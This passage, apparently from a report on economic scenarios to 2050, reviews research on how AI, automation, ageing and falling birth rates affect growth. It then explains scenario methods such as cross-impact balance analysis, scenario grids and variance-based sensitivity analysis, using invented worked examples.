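In Jones and Tonetti's full model, workers can move and automation also speeds up research. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have in American business generally, by 3.6 points a year, economic growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, by 9.5 points a year, growth nears 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. An infinite income is a sign that the model has broken down, but the result still clearly points to faster growth.

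The fast version starts from growth of 4.2% a year. The Congressional Budget Office expects 1.8% through 2036, so this version doesn't describe the present US economy, though it could describe a later one.

In the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor, an investor who heard Jones speak, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the disagreement between economists and AI optimists largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

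Jones and Tonetti's history supports both larger and smaller estimates of AI's effect on growth. They estimate that at least 87% of TFP growth in American business since 1950 would not have happened if the set of automated tasks had not changed after that year. Faster machines doing the same tasks added little, which is why cheap computing did not transform growth. Most of the growth came from moving new tasks from people to machines, and AI may speed up that shift. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accepts that growth would accelerate once machines did the vast majority of tasks, but argues that the time needed to reach that point delays the large gains.

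Even the historical estimates are shaky. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to measure how many tasks each industry had automated, and they call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate was half the tool's estimate, machines' estimated lead over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

A projection to 2050 depends on how many tasks will still need people by then. If machines could do unlimited amounts of 95% of tasks, the model's output would be about 3.6 times as large, and growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve at the other 5%. A weak-link scenario can therefore include a very large rise in GDP. The 2% growth trend is good evidence against explosive growth from any single ability, such as coding, but much weaker evidence about a technology that gains new abilities every few months. A set of scenarios for 2050 therefore has no good basis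 for leaving out rapid growth.

### What economists have measured so far

In June 2026 the Bank of Korea reported on the first three years of generative AI at work, using the survey of 5,512 workers cited earlier. According to the Herald Business reporter Kim Byeo-ri, workers who used AI cut their working time by 3.8%, or about 1.5 hours in a 40-hour week. The bank estimated that productivity would have risen by about 1% if they had used all of the saved time for extra work. But the correlation between the time workers saved and the increase in the work they completed was zero.

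The bank's economists blame unchanged procedures and a lack of better work for employees to move on to. Consistent with this, self-employed people, professionals and heavy users, who have more reason or more freedom to use the time saved, did produce more. The survey predates the AI agents now in use and relies on workers' answers. Even so, it tests the task formula's assumption that savings on a task become extra output.

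The pattern resembles what economists call a productivity J-curve. When a major technology arrives, firms spend time and money reorganising, and output statistics mostly miss that investment. Measured productivity is flat or falls at first and rises later. This is a reasonable account of electric motors, but the same account could be given for a technology that never raised productivity, so a projection that relies on the J-curve ought to state when the rise should appear.

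Studies of particular jobs find much larger gains. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Goldman Sachs had found gains of about 30% in two uses of AI but no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy. In April, Gourinchas said the IMF did not yet see AI's effect in economy-wide data, according to Lokmat Times' *AI boom yet to lift global productivity* (2026). Large gains in particular jobs and no visible effect across the economy can both be true, because a 30% gain in work that makes up 3% of the economy raises output by about 0.9%. Spread over three years, that is well within the usual error of productivity statistics.

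Aldasoro and colleagues find that economies better prepared for AI in 2023 had faster growth in labour productivity over the next two years. But those economies are also richer and more digital, and US investment was booming, so the correlation may have little to do with people using AI.

The AI investment boom is easier to see than productivity gains, and easy to mistake for them. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that US spending on data centres, the equipment inside them and factories for IT hardware has climbed to 0.8% of GDP. The direct addition to GDP is smaller, because countries that build data centres often import much of the equipment, which counts towards other countries' GDP. Rising share prices have also encouraged American households to spend more. Aldasoro and colleagues still consider the size and persistence of the productivity gains highly uncertain.

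Spending on data centre construction adds to GDP while it lasts, whether or not anyone uses the centres well. A projection that starts from US GDP in 2026 therefore already includes some of the construction boom. Extending recent growth to 2050 and then adding the task formula's gain would count part of AI's effect twice.

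## How ageing, births, AI and the economy affect one another

In the worked example so far, AI has changed only output per hour. Raising the growth of output per hour by 0.5 percentage points a year for ten years raises GDP in 2050 by 5%, the shrinking workforce lowers it by 11%, and neither figure depends on the other. Many published scenarios also treat the two effects as independent. But if a shortage of workers leads firms to automate faster, the countries that age most will also gain most from AI, and a scenario with few workers and slow AI is less likely than it would be if the effects were independent. That scenario is more likely if AI can't do the jobs that older societies most need done.

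### Does a shortage of workers speed up automation?

Economists have argued since the 1930s that firms look for ways to save on whatever is scarce. In 2010, Daron Acemoglu worked out when this holds for labour. A shortage of workers encourages technology that replaces them, because each machine saves a higher wage, but discourages technology that makes workers more useful, because there are fewer people to use it. AI both replaces workers and makes them more useful, so we can't tell from theory alone whether ageing encourages or discourages it.

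Evidence from earlier machines mostly suggests that ageing leads to more automation. In 2017 Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that countries that aged faster between 1990 and 2015 did not have slower economic growth. In 2022 they found that ageing countries and ageing American regions adopted robots and other automation sooner, especially in industries that rely on young and middle-aged workers.

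Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, extended this work to seven decades. They compared births per 100 people in 107 countries in 1950 with economic growth from 1970, when children born in 1950 reached working age, to 2020. They adjusted for each country's initial output and its numbers of younger and older adults.

Countries whose 1950 birth rate was lower by one birth per 100 people had about 26% higher GDP per working-age adult by 2020. That gap in birth rates is large but not unusual; the American rate in 1950 was 1.6 births per 100 people below Mexico's. Lower birth rates had almost no measurable effect on total GDP. The four economists estimate that a birth rate lower by one per 100 people leaves about 15% fewer people of working age after 50 years, which would by itself cut GDP by about 9%. But total factor productivity in these countries was about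 16% higher, which more than offset the loss. They also had more capital, more high-tech exports and a larger share of patents in computing.

Low birth rates make a population both smaller and older. To separate the two effects, Acemoglu and colleagues studied deaths in the Second World War in 31 countries. Civilian deaths affected all ages, while military deaths were mainly of young men. Military deaths equal to 1% of the population were associated with GDP per head about 9% higher in 1985. Civilian deaths on the same scale were associated with GDP per head about 4% lower, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. They conclude that a shortage of young workers caused the gain. The results support this, but the sample is small, and the estimated effect of military deaths is half as large in the 18 countries with data on age.

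If the main result held for the invented country, its shrinking workforce would not reduce its output. Output per hour would grow by about 2.0% a year instead of 1.5%, and GDP in 2050 would be $1,094 billion instead of $970 billion. However, if the 1.5% comes from the recent record of ageing countries, it already includes some of this response, and adding the full offset would count that part twice.

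### Doubts about the birth-rate result

The estimate assumes that nothing else linked to 1950 birth rates affected growth after 1970. In its favour, there is no effect on output per working-age adult until the smaller generation reaches working age. But the estimate shrinks as the economists allow for more differences between countries. When they include schooling, urbanisation and world region together, the gain falls from 23 log points (the 26% above) to 4, with a standard error of 12.

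The American evidence is stronger. Across 722 local labour markets, a birth rate one point lower in 1940 was associated with wages about 16% higher by 2020, or about 7% higher with all the controls. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, doubts that this shows the effect of scarce labour. Talented people and knowledge industries moved to cities such as Boston and San Francisco after 1970, which could have raised wages there regardless of the 1940 birth rate. Some of the working paper's checks also need correcting. Its table for local labour markets lists the same estimates twice, once as weighted by population and once as unweighted.

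NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), a summary from the US research organisation that issued the paper, makes the finding on total GDP sound stronger than it is. It states that lower birth rates raise income per worker "without reducing total economic output". The estimated effect on GDP is close to zero, but its 95% range runs from 22% lower to 30% higher, and as Smith points out, failing to find a loss does not show that there is none.

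Applying the result to the future is even harder. The world's average birth rate in 1950 was 3.78 per 100 people. Today it is 0.6 in Japan and 0.46 in South Korea. Smith quotes the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, who says that about 40% of a population remains after a century if fertility is 1.56 children per woman, but about 3.5% if it is 0.75. Both rates count as low fertility in a statistical comparison, but the historical data contain nothing like 0.75. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves give a similar warning, particularly about China.

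Fumio Hayashi found in 2025 that falling birth rates help growth while fertility is above replacement and harm it once fertility is below. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that Hayashi's results change with the sample and method, but so does their own cross-country estimate. The dispute matters for projections to 2050 because everyone who turns 20 by then was or will be born between 2006 and 2030. A scenario can reasonably include some extra automation in ageing countries, but the assumption that it fully offsets the economic harm from ageing belongs at the optimistic end of the range.

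### Whether AI can do the missing work

Even if firms want to automate, AI may not be able to do the work that ageing leaves undone. *Old workers, young machines* (Rees, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, finds that AI and robots can most readily replace workers in industries with young workforces, such as finance. Agriculture and health care employ many people, have older workforces and offer less scope for automation.

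In the invented country, 7.5 million people work in 2026 and 6.65 million in 2050. Suppose 900,000 of the workers in 2026 are in health and care. The number of people aged 65 and over rises by 21%, from 3.8 to 4.6 million. If the need for health and care workers rises in step and AI can't do their work, the country will need about 1.09 million of them in 2050. All other industries then lose about 1.04 million workers, or 16% of their staff, while the whole workforce shrinks by 11%. AI would have to make up that larger loss, and a scenario with a single national figure for AI's gains would not show this.

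*A potential boost from AI in ageing societies*, an OECD paper by André and Schief, uses an international survey of adult skills to estimate how much of people's work AI could affect at different ages. Overall exposure is highest in middle age. Exposure to automation, as opposed to help with the job, is highest among the young and falls quickly with age, because AI tends to complement experience. This is good news for a country that wants people to retire later. But in a country short of young workers, AI could replace the tasks they learn from, which might leave fewer experienced workers in 2050. The effect on the number of experienced workers is conjecture, and exposure measures what AI could do, not what employers have done with it.

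*AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy* (2025), a paper from the Wharton School's Pension Research Council, cites studies that found earlier automation and digitalisation hurt older workers more than others. If AI has the same effect, it could push people in their sixties out of work, whereas the projections assume that more of them will keep working.

Oleksandr Kovalenko (2026), summarising an OECD article for Ukraine's national repository of academic texts, reports that ageing could reduce annual growth in income per head by up to 0.8 percentage points in some OECD countries over the coming decades. AI could add up to one point a year for ten years if it spreads as fast as earlier digital technologies. At these upper figures, AI would raise income per head by about 10% in total, while ageing would lower it by about 17% if its effect lasted for all 24 years to 2050. To offset the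 loss from ageing, AI would need to keep adding to growth after its first decade.

Ageing can also affect the workforce through politics. *Aging workforces are becoming a major drag on economic growth* (Allwork.Space, 2025) reports a 2025 finding by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development that none of the measures that could compensate for falling birth rates is popular. Older voters and leaders make such measures harder to pass because they favour protecting pensions and restricting migration. In the invented country, ending net migration would remove 4.4% of the working-age population by 2050. A scenario that combines rapid ageing with high immigration may therefore be less plausible than either assumption on its own.

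### AI's effect on births

AI could raise or lower birth rates, and the evidence for either is thin. Yango studies the question with a life-cycle model, in which people work, save and choose how many children to have when young, and live on their savings when old. Each child takes a fixed share of the parents' working time. Firms produce with labour, ordinary capital and AI capital. Better AI raises output and wages unless it replaces workers much more easily than most estimates suggest.

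In this model, an improvement in AI raises births modestly. Higher wages let a household afford more children, but they also increase the pay lost for each hour spent with a child. With the logarithmic preferences that Yango uses, these two effects cancel exactly, so births rise only if the household's other income, such as dividends, grows faster than wages. For example, if dividends equal 10% of full-time pay and AI raises them by half while wages stay the same, births rise by about 4.5%, from 1.50 children per woman to 1.57. Longer lives reduce births because people save more for a longer retirement.

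The model has two generations and no trade with other countries, and its households do not worry about losing their jobs. It therefore leaves out the possibility that a young couple whose careers AI has made uncertain would postpone children even if average income rose.

Goldin (2024) finds in *Babies and the Macroeconomy* that the countries with the lowest fertility today grew very quickly in the decades after the Second World War, following long periods of stagnation. Their economies changed faster than beliefs about family life, and the resulting conflicts between generations and between men and women reduced births. A sudden AI boom might have a similar effect. But Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent fall in births has come mainly from poor and middle-income countries, and from women with less money and schooling, so rising wealth can't be the whole explanation. A forecaster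 who includes an effect of AI on births therefore has to guess its direction as well as its size. The guess hardly affects projections of the 2050 workforce, because few of the children concerned will have started work by then.

### Fewer people and fewer ideas

Population could also affect productivity through research, as Charles Jones explained in a 2022 article, *The End of Economic Growth?* Many people can use the same idea at once, so a new design or method can raise output across the economy. If ideas come from people, a shrinking population eventually produces fewer new ideas each year, and living standards stop rising.

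In the simplest version, the growth rate of productivity is proportional to the number of researchers. The table starts in 2026, with productivity at 100 and growing by 1% a year, and tracks it under three assumptions about research.

| Number of researchers | Productivity in 2050 | In 2100 | In the very long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.5% a year | 125 | 186 | levels off at 739 |
| Stays constant | 127 | 210 | no limit |
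| Grows by 3% a year, counting AI researchers | 142 | 1,542 | no limit |

By 2050 the shrinking research workforce lowers productivity by only 1.4%. The population argument therefore matters for the next century but has little effect on a projection that ends in 24 years. Firms can also hire a larger share of the population as researchers for some time. The argument applies to the world as a whole, because a small country, or one with few births, can grow quickly by using other countries' inventions. Acemoglu and colleagues compare countries, so they go too far in treating their results as evidence against this kind of model.

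AI that does research could matter much more by 2050, as the last row shows. The Bank for International Settlements says in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) that if AI systems can create technology and improve themselves, the number of human researchers could stop being a limit. It cites Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who show that growth could then keep accelerating if AI is a close enough substitute for human labour. The 3% in the table is an invented figure, and it implies growth of about 9% a year by 2100. Whether growth could reach such rates depends on the tasks that still need people, as in the weak-link models.

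Demand could be another limit on automation. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that very large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes to investment and shrink the consumer market, leaving developers of new AI with fewer sales to recover their costs. Smith objects on similar grounds to the idea that scarce workers encourage automation, because workers are also customers, and a firm has less reason to buy robots if fewer people will buy its products. Ageing would add to either effect where it reduces the number of consumers.

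### Models that carry the links

Overlapping-generations models combine several of these links. They follow many age groups at the same time, as each works, saves, pays taxes and retires. Their combined savings form the supply of capital, and wages and interest rates adjust until firms want to use all the labour and capital available.

*The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) presents a model with 17 regions, people aged 0 to 100 and three levels of skill, in which capital can move between regions. Each year, every region either keeps its present technology or adopts a more automated one that uses more capital and less labour. Adoption is profitable where labour is expensive and capital is cheap. The model has over three million equations, and a computer usually solves it within two hours.

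The economists ran the model with the UN's 2017 population projections and then with its 2024 projections, in which world population in 2100 is 8.9% lower. With the newer projections, world GDP in 2100 was 10% lower, but growth in output per worker and choices about automation in each region hardly changed. This result contrasts with the findings of Acemoglu and colleagues. In this model, investors move capital out of a region that is losing workers, so labour there doesn't become much more expensive and firms have little extra reason to automate. Whether a shrinking workforce leads to automation thus depends partly on how freely capital moves, which scenarios for a single country seldom specify.

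The same mechanism changes the distribution of gains from AI. Benzell and Ye had earlier used a version of the model to simulate a transformation in which capital's share of US income rises from about 34% to 60%. US GDP in 2050 was 71% higher than in the baseline, but world GDP was almost unchanged. Regions with cheap labour, including China, put off adopting the new technology and lost investment to the US. Liu and McKibbin's AI run gives every region the same boost and raises growth everywhere. The results differ mainly because the modellers made different assumptions about adoption, and there is not yet data to show which is right. In October 2026 the IMF said AI could help offset Asia's shrinking workforces, provided adoption spreads evenly across the region (AsiaOne, *Productivity gains from AI could help offset Asia's ageing population problem*, 2026). Benzell and Ye's simulation does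 not meet that condition.

Ageing also lowers interest rates, because older populations hold more savings, which makes capital plentiful and reduces its return. AI raises interest rates by increasing the demand for capital. With the 2024 population projections, the real return on capital falls from 5.9% in 2017 to 1.6% in 2100, but under transformative AI it is 6.1%. Yango's much smaller model also finds that ageing lowers the return and AI raises it. For every percentage point that interest rates rise, a government that owes 95% of GDP, as Britain's does, eventually pays about 0.95% of GDP more in interest each year. A scenario with fast AI growth and unchanged interest rates therefore makes the public finances look healthier than they would be.

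Economists disagree even about how ageing alone affects the return on capital. Adrien Auclert and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the return would be higher in 2100 than now. Benzell and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Auclert's method, which compares settled states of the economy and leaves out the decades of adjustment between them.

Pensions also link ageing to the economy. If pensions keep pace with national income per head, the world's average payroll tax almost doubles, from 13.1% of covered earnings in 2017 to 25.4% in 2100. Young workers then have less to save, which reduces the supply of capital and can undo the gain from having more equipment per worker. Models that include pensions can therefore give gloomier results than models that include only the number of workers.

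Benzell and colleagues still fix many things in advance. Births, deaths and migration follow the UN's figures, so in the model neither AI nor high taxes can change how many children people have or where they move. The retirement age is also fixed. Each region produces a single good, so the model can't include a separate care sector that AI can't help. Adding these links would require estimates of how strong each one is, and economists do not yet agree on the direction of several of them.

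## How the assumptions are combined and which of them matter most

Most organisations that publish scenarios for 2050 have no model that links births, AI and growth. They choose values for each assumption and combine them. Some write a few stories about the future and derive numbers from each one. Others pick several values for each assumption and calculate a grid of results covering every combination. A reader can use a grid to work out how much each assumption contributes to the range of results. This is usually impossible with stories, because several assumptions change at once from one story to the next.

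### Sets that start from stories

The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which come from climate research, are among the most widely used socioeconomic scenarios (Tschumi, 2026). Researchers published them in 2015 for the IPCC's sixth assessment report. The five pathways are stories about worlds in which it is easier or harder to cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate. Demographers and economists turned each story into projections of population and GDP. In SSP1, the "green road", governments invest more in education and health, birth rates fall sooner and people value well-being above economic growth, according to Global Data Lab's *Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs)*. SSP2, the "middle of the road", broadly continues current trends.

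The consultancy Oxford Economics sells a set of three scenarios. "Technology Revolution" is a future of high growth, with AI, automation, clear regulation and global cooperation. "Secular Stagnation" combines weak investment, an ageing population and little technical progress, and "Fractured World" has trade barriers and geopolitical tension. *Megatrends Scenarios* explains that the firm runs all three, and a baseline, through a single global model that covers 87 countries to 2060, so any difference between the results comes from the assumptions.

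The birth rate is one of those assumptions. Oxford Economics' *Mapping the uncertain demographic future* (2025) puts world population in 2060 at 10.2 billion in the baseline, 9.1 billion in Secular Stagnation and 11.4 billion in Tech Revolution, which uses the UN's high-fertility variant. Gulf Times, a newspaper in Qatar, summarises the reasoning. In Secular Stagnation, young people make up less of the workforce, so firms invest and innovate less and productivity grows more slowly. In Tech Revolution, a younger and larger workforce raises demand and capacity, and rapid technical progress adds to growth.

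This pairing makes the results hard to interpret. Extra births add only about 1% or 2% to the workforce by 2050, so almost all the extra growth in Tech Revolution up to then must come from technology, but a reader who sees only the totals could easily credit the births. The link between young workers and innovation is also the opposite of what Acemoglu and colleagues found when they compared countries. The high-fertility variant already looks wrong for Chile, Colombia and South Korea, where Gulf Times reports that fertility has fallen below even the UN's low scenario.

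In *Beyond Tomorrow*, a report from the consulting firm BCG, Lang, Iny and colleagues (2026) narrowed more than a hundred trends to the 20 they thought most likely to shape 2050. For the uncertain ones, such as technology and trade, they listed several possible endpoints, then grouped compatible ones into four scenarios. They took numbers from published projections where several good ones existed, and otherwise adjusted a mainstream forecast or relied on past trends and judgement.

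| | World GDP growth per year | Growth in output per hour, rich countries | Hours per worker per year | Births per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Abundance | 5.0% | 5.7% | 1,600 | 2.15 |
| Digital Darwinism | 4.0% | 3.8% | 1,900 | 2.00 |
| Climate Coalition | 2.5% | 1.9% | 2,070 | 1.95 |
| Battling Blocs | 1.8% | 1.0% | 2,070 | 2.20 |
| Recent figure | 3.4% | 2.0% | 2,100 | 2.24 |

BCG's numbers are surprisingly consistent for a set that began as stories, as a rough check with the four-number identity for GDP shows. If world population grows by 0.7% a year, roughly the UN's medium path to 2050, BCG's figures for GDP, hours and the share of adults in the labour force imply that output per hour grows by 5.7% a year in AI Abundance, 3.6% in Digital Darwinism, 1.8% in Climate Coalition and 1.0% in Battling Blocs. These are almost exactly the rates in the table, although BCG gives them for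 rich countries only.

The check also shows that the gap between 1.8% and 5.0% can be explained without differences in population. Fertility rates in BCG's scenarios differ by at most a quarter of a child per woman, whereas the UN's high and low variants differ by a whole child. Fertility in the scenarios also has no relation to growth. Battling Blocs has the highest fertility, because governments pay people to have children, but the lowest growth. AI Abundance has the second-highest fertility, because people work less and childcare is universal, and the highest growth. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's estimate of world fertility today, at most 2.19, is already below the Battling Blocs figure for 2050.

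The three sets connect births with prosperity in different ways. In SSP1 an earlier fall in birth rates accompanies rising well-being, in Tech Revolution high birth rates accompany fast growth, and in BCG's set there is no pattern. Each pairing has a defensible explanation. A company that plans with only one of these sets will probably mistake the assumed pairing for a finding.

Stories also depend heavily on what their authors leave out. Lang and colleagues exclude self-improving AI, and AI agents and robots that replace most human labour, as shocks they don't expect leaders to plan for. Growth of 5.0% is slightly above the 4.8% average of the fastest 25-year period since 1850, which ended in 1975. The 5.0% is an upper limit only for the cases they kept, because AI does much more in the ones they excluded. The set also has no baseline, since none of the four worlds continues present trends.

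### Checking whether the assumptions fit together

Authors of stories usually rely on their own sense of which assumptions belong together. Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed in 2001, replaces this with a calculation. Experts take the assumptions two at a time and judge how strongly one state of the first promotes or hinders each state of the second, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. To test a scenario, the analyst adds up the scores that its states give to one another. The scenario is consistent if, for every assumption, no other state gets a higher total than the one in the scenario:

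**Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l), for every assumption j and every state l**

Here zᵢ is the state that the scenario gives to assumption i, and C is the table of expert scores.

A small invented example has three assumptions with two states each: immigration is high or low, firms adopt AI fast or slowly, and the economy is strong or weak. Each row of the table gives the effect of one state on the other assumptions. The opposite states, such as low immigration, have the opposite effects.

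| | Effect on high immigration | Effect on fast AI adoption | Effect on a strong economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High immigration | | −1 | +1 |
| Fast AI adoption | −1 | | +2 |
| Strong economy | +2 | +2 | |

High immigration slightly discourages AI adoption because firms can find workers more easily. Fast AI adoption slightly reduces immigration because there are fewer jobs to fill. A strong economy attracts migrants and gives firms money to invest.

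One scenario combines high immigration, slow AI adoption and a strong economy. High immigration gives fast adoption a score of −1 and the strong economy gives it +2, for a total of +1. Slow adoption totals −1, so the scenario fails because it contains the less well-supported state. Two of the eight combinations pass this test. One has high immigration, fast adoption and a strong economy, and the other has low immigration, slow adoption and a weak economy.

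If the experts instead think that AI reduces the need for immigrants more sharply, and that score changes from −1 to −3, two scenarios again pass, but they are different ones. A strong economy with fast AI adoption now has low immigration, and a weak economy with slow adoption has high immigration. A single judgement on an unsettled question therefore determines which scenarios planners see. Both versions also leave out a case that a finance ministry might well want to examine, in which firms adopt AI quickly but the economy stays weak.

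The method can rule out almost every scenario. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, gives an example of five acquaintances who influence one another's opinions. Each can agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent, which makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and only two are consistent. He also describes a quicker search than testing every combination, in which the analyst starts with any scenario, switches each poorly supported state to the best-supported one, and repeats this until nothing changes. With the original scores in the example above, a scenario with high immigration, slow adoption and a weak economy changes to low immigration after one step and then stays the same. With some sets of judgements, the search cycles through the same scenarios and never settles.

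The method revealed problems in older climate scenarios that their authors had missed. Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, tested the four main storylines from the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, which researchers had used widely for years. The storylines varied widely in internal consistency, and the set had too few scenarios with very carbon-intensive development.

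A consistent scenario can still be improbable. Song, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency of Energy Transition*, recommend the method as a filter before analysts run a numerical model, but stress that it assigns no probabilities. They add that the result depends on which assumptions analysts include and on experts' subjective scores.

Collecting the scores is slow because 15 assumptions with three states each require experts to make 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 judgements. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) instead used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to score assumptions about Germany's energy transition to 2050. The model simulated five experts with different specialities, who argued before agreeing on each score and on their confidence in it. The researchers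 then ran many simulations in five-year steps, varying the scores at random, and by more where confidence was low, to see which scenarios remained consistent.

The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, so anyone can look up why a score is +2 and not +1. Few human panels leave such a record. But five experts played by one model share its training data and blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people. Ross and Ross note that a scenario can pass the consistency test without making a coherent story. The method also does not model a sudden break with the past, as they acknowledge, and this is a serious gap for projections of AI.

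### A grid of 27 scenarios

A grid involves no judgement about which assumptions belong together. The following illustration is for an invented country that is ageing slightly faster than the one in earlier examples. Its GDP in 2026 is 100. Three assumptions have three levels each:

- The workforce in 2050 is 85, 86 or 87 (2026 = 100), for low, medium and high fertility. The gaps are small because few of the children concerned are old enough to work by then.
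- AI adds 0.1, 0.5 or 1.0 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker, which covers most of the published estimates that stop short of full automation.
- Other sources of productivity add 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 points a year.

The formula for GDP in 2050 is:

**GDP = workforce index × e^(24 × total yearly gain)**

With medium fertility, 0.5 points from AI and 1.0 from other sources, the total gain is 1.5% a year. GDP in 2050 is then 86 × e^(24 × 0.015) = 86 × 1.433 = 123. The table shows all 27 results.

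| AI adds | Other productivity adds | Low fertility | Medium fertility | High fertility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 111 | 112 | 113 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 125 | 126 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 108 | 109 | 111 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 122 | 123 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 137 | 139 | 141 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 122 | 123 | 125 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 137 | 139 | 141 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 155 | 157 | 159 |

The results run from 98 to 159. GDP hardly changes across a row but changes a great deal down a column. Several combinations also give the same result. For example, 0.5 points from AI and 1.0 from elsewhere have the same effect as 1.0 from AI and 0.5 from elsewhere. A GDP of 123 in 2050 would therefore not by itself show how much AI contributed.

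The number of scenarios in a grid grows quickly with the number of assumptions. Five assumptions with three levels each would need 243 scenarios, and the 15 assumptions in Ross and Ross's study would need more than 14 million. Studies therefore vary only a few assumptions, and any they omit appear to have no effect. The grid above represents demography by births alone and omits migration, which has the larger effect by 2050. In the earlier example, migration changed the size of the workforce several times as much as births did.

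### Changing one assumption at a time

The simplest sensitivity analysis holds every assumption but one at its middle level and moves that one from its lowest to its highest.

| Assumption | GDP at the lowest level | GDP at the highest level | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility | 122 | 125 | 2% |
| AI | 112 | 139 | 24% |
| Other productivity | 109 | 139 | 27% |

Analysts often draw these ranges as horizontal bars with the longest at the top, in what they call a tornado chart.

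Each difference depends on how strongly GDP responds to an assumption and how wide a range the author gives it. An extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth a year raises GDP in 2050 by 2.4%, whether it comes from AI or another source. Other productivity shows a larger difference than AI only because its range is 1.0 points wide and AI's is 0.9.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) separates the two by testing equal steps. Brookings reports what happens to US debt if an assumption in the 2025 baseline changes by 0.1 percentage points in each of the next ten years:

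| Change | Effect on debt in 2035, in percentage points of GDP |
|---|---|
| Slower productivity growth | +2.5 |
| Slower growth of the labour force | +1.2 |
| Higher interest rates | +0.8 |
| Higher interest rates and higher inflation | −0.5 |

Changing each assumption by the same amount shows which has the strongest effect per unit, but not which is the most uncertain. An error of a tenth of a percentage point is small for productivity growth over ten years, but for labour force growth it may be small or large, depending on immigration policy.

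The last two rows show a weakness of changing one assumption at a time. Higher interest rates alone increase the debt ratio, but if inflation rises with them, as often happens, the ratio falls because inflation raises GDP in dollars. The test with interest rates alone is correct, but the situation it describes may seldom occur. Both tests also hold everything else at its baseline, and the results can be quite different in a corner of the grid, where several assumptions take extreme values at once.

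### Dividing the spread among the assumptions

Variance decomposition uses all 27 results at once. The variance is the average squared distance of the results from their mean. Taking the logarithm of GDP turns the multiplication in the formula into a sum:

**ln GDP = ln(workforce index) + 24 × AI gain + 24 × other gain**

Because the grid combines every level of each assumption with every level of the other two, the variance of the sum equals the sum of the three variances. The calculation treats all 27 scenarios as equally likely by giving them the same weight, which is also an assumption.

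| Assumption | Variance of its term | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Fertility | 0.0001 | 0.5% |
| AI | 0.0078 | 45% |
| Other productivity | 0.0096 | 55% |
| **Total** | **0.0175** | **100%** |

Shares of variance exaggerate the differences between assumptions because variance grows with the square of the range. The range for AI is a tenth narrower than the range for other productivity, but its variance is about a fifth smaller. Fertility, with a swing of 2%, has a share close to zero. The swings are the better guide to how much GDP could change, while the shares show which assumption would reduce the uncertainty most if its value were known.

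For 2050, the answer is clear in this grid. Perfect knowledge of future birth rates would leave 99.5% of the variance in GDP.

### When assumptions interact

The logarithm works here because the model is a simple product. In many models the effect of one assumption depends on another in ways that no such trick removes. Sobol indices, which take their name from the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol, can handle these models. The first-order index of an input Xᵢ is the share of the variance in the result Y that the input explains by itself:

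**Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y)**

To calculate it, the analyst fixes the input at one level, averages the result over all levels of the other inputs, repeats this for each level, and measures how much the averages vary. The total index also includes every interaction in which the input takes part:

**Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except Xᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y)**

An earlier table showed the share of all work done with AI, which is the share of tasks AI can do (30% or 70%) times the share of those tasks in which people use it (45% or 90%). The four results were 13.5%, 27%, 31.5% and 63%, with a mean of 33.75% and a variance of about 329 squared percentage points.

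The average over both levels of adoption is 20.25 when capability is low and 47.25 when capability is high. The variance of these two averages is 182, so the first-order index of capability is 182 ÷ 329, or about 55%. The same steps give about 38% for adoption. The remaining 6% or so comes from the interaction, because wider adoption has a larger effect when AI can do more. The total indices are about 62% for capability and 45% for adoption, and they add up to more than 100% because each includes the interaction.

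Starting from 13.5%, better capability alone adds 18 percentage points and wider adoption alone adds 13.5, for a sum of 31.5. Changing both adds 49.5 points, so changing one assumption at a time would miss part of their combined effect.

The indices take a long time to compute for large models. A common method multiplies a sample size of perhaps a thousand by two more than the number of inputs, so three inputs require 5,000 runs. Benzell and colleagues' model of the world economy takes up to two hours per run, so 5,000 runs could take more than a year on one computer. This is one reason the largest models often come with only a few scenarios.

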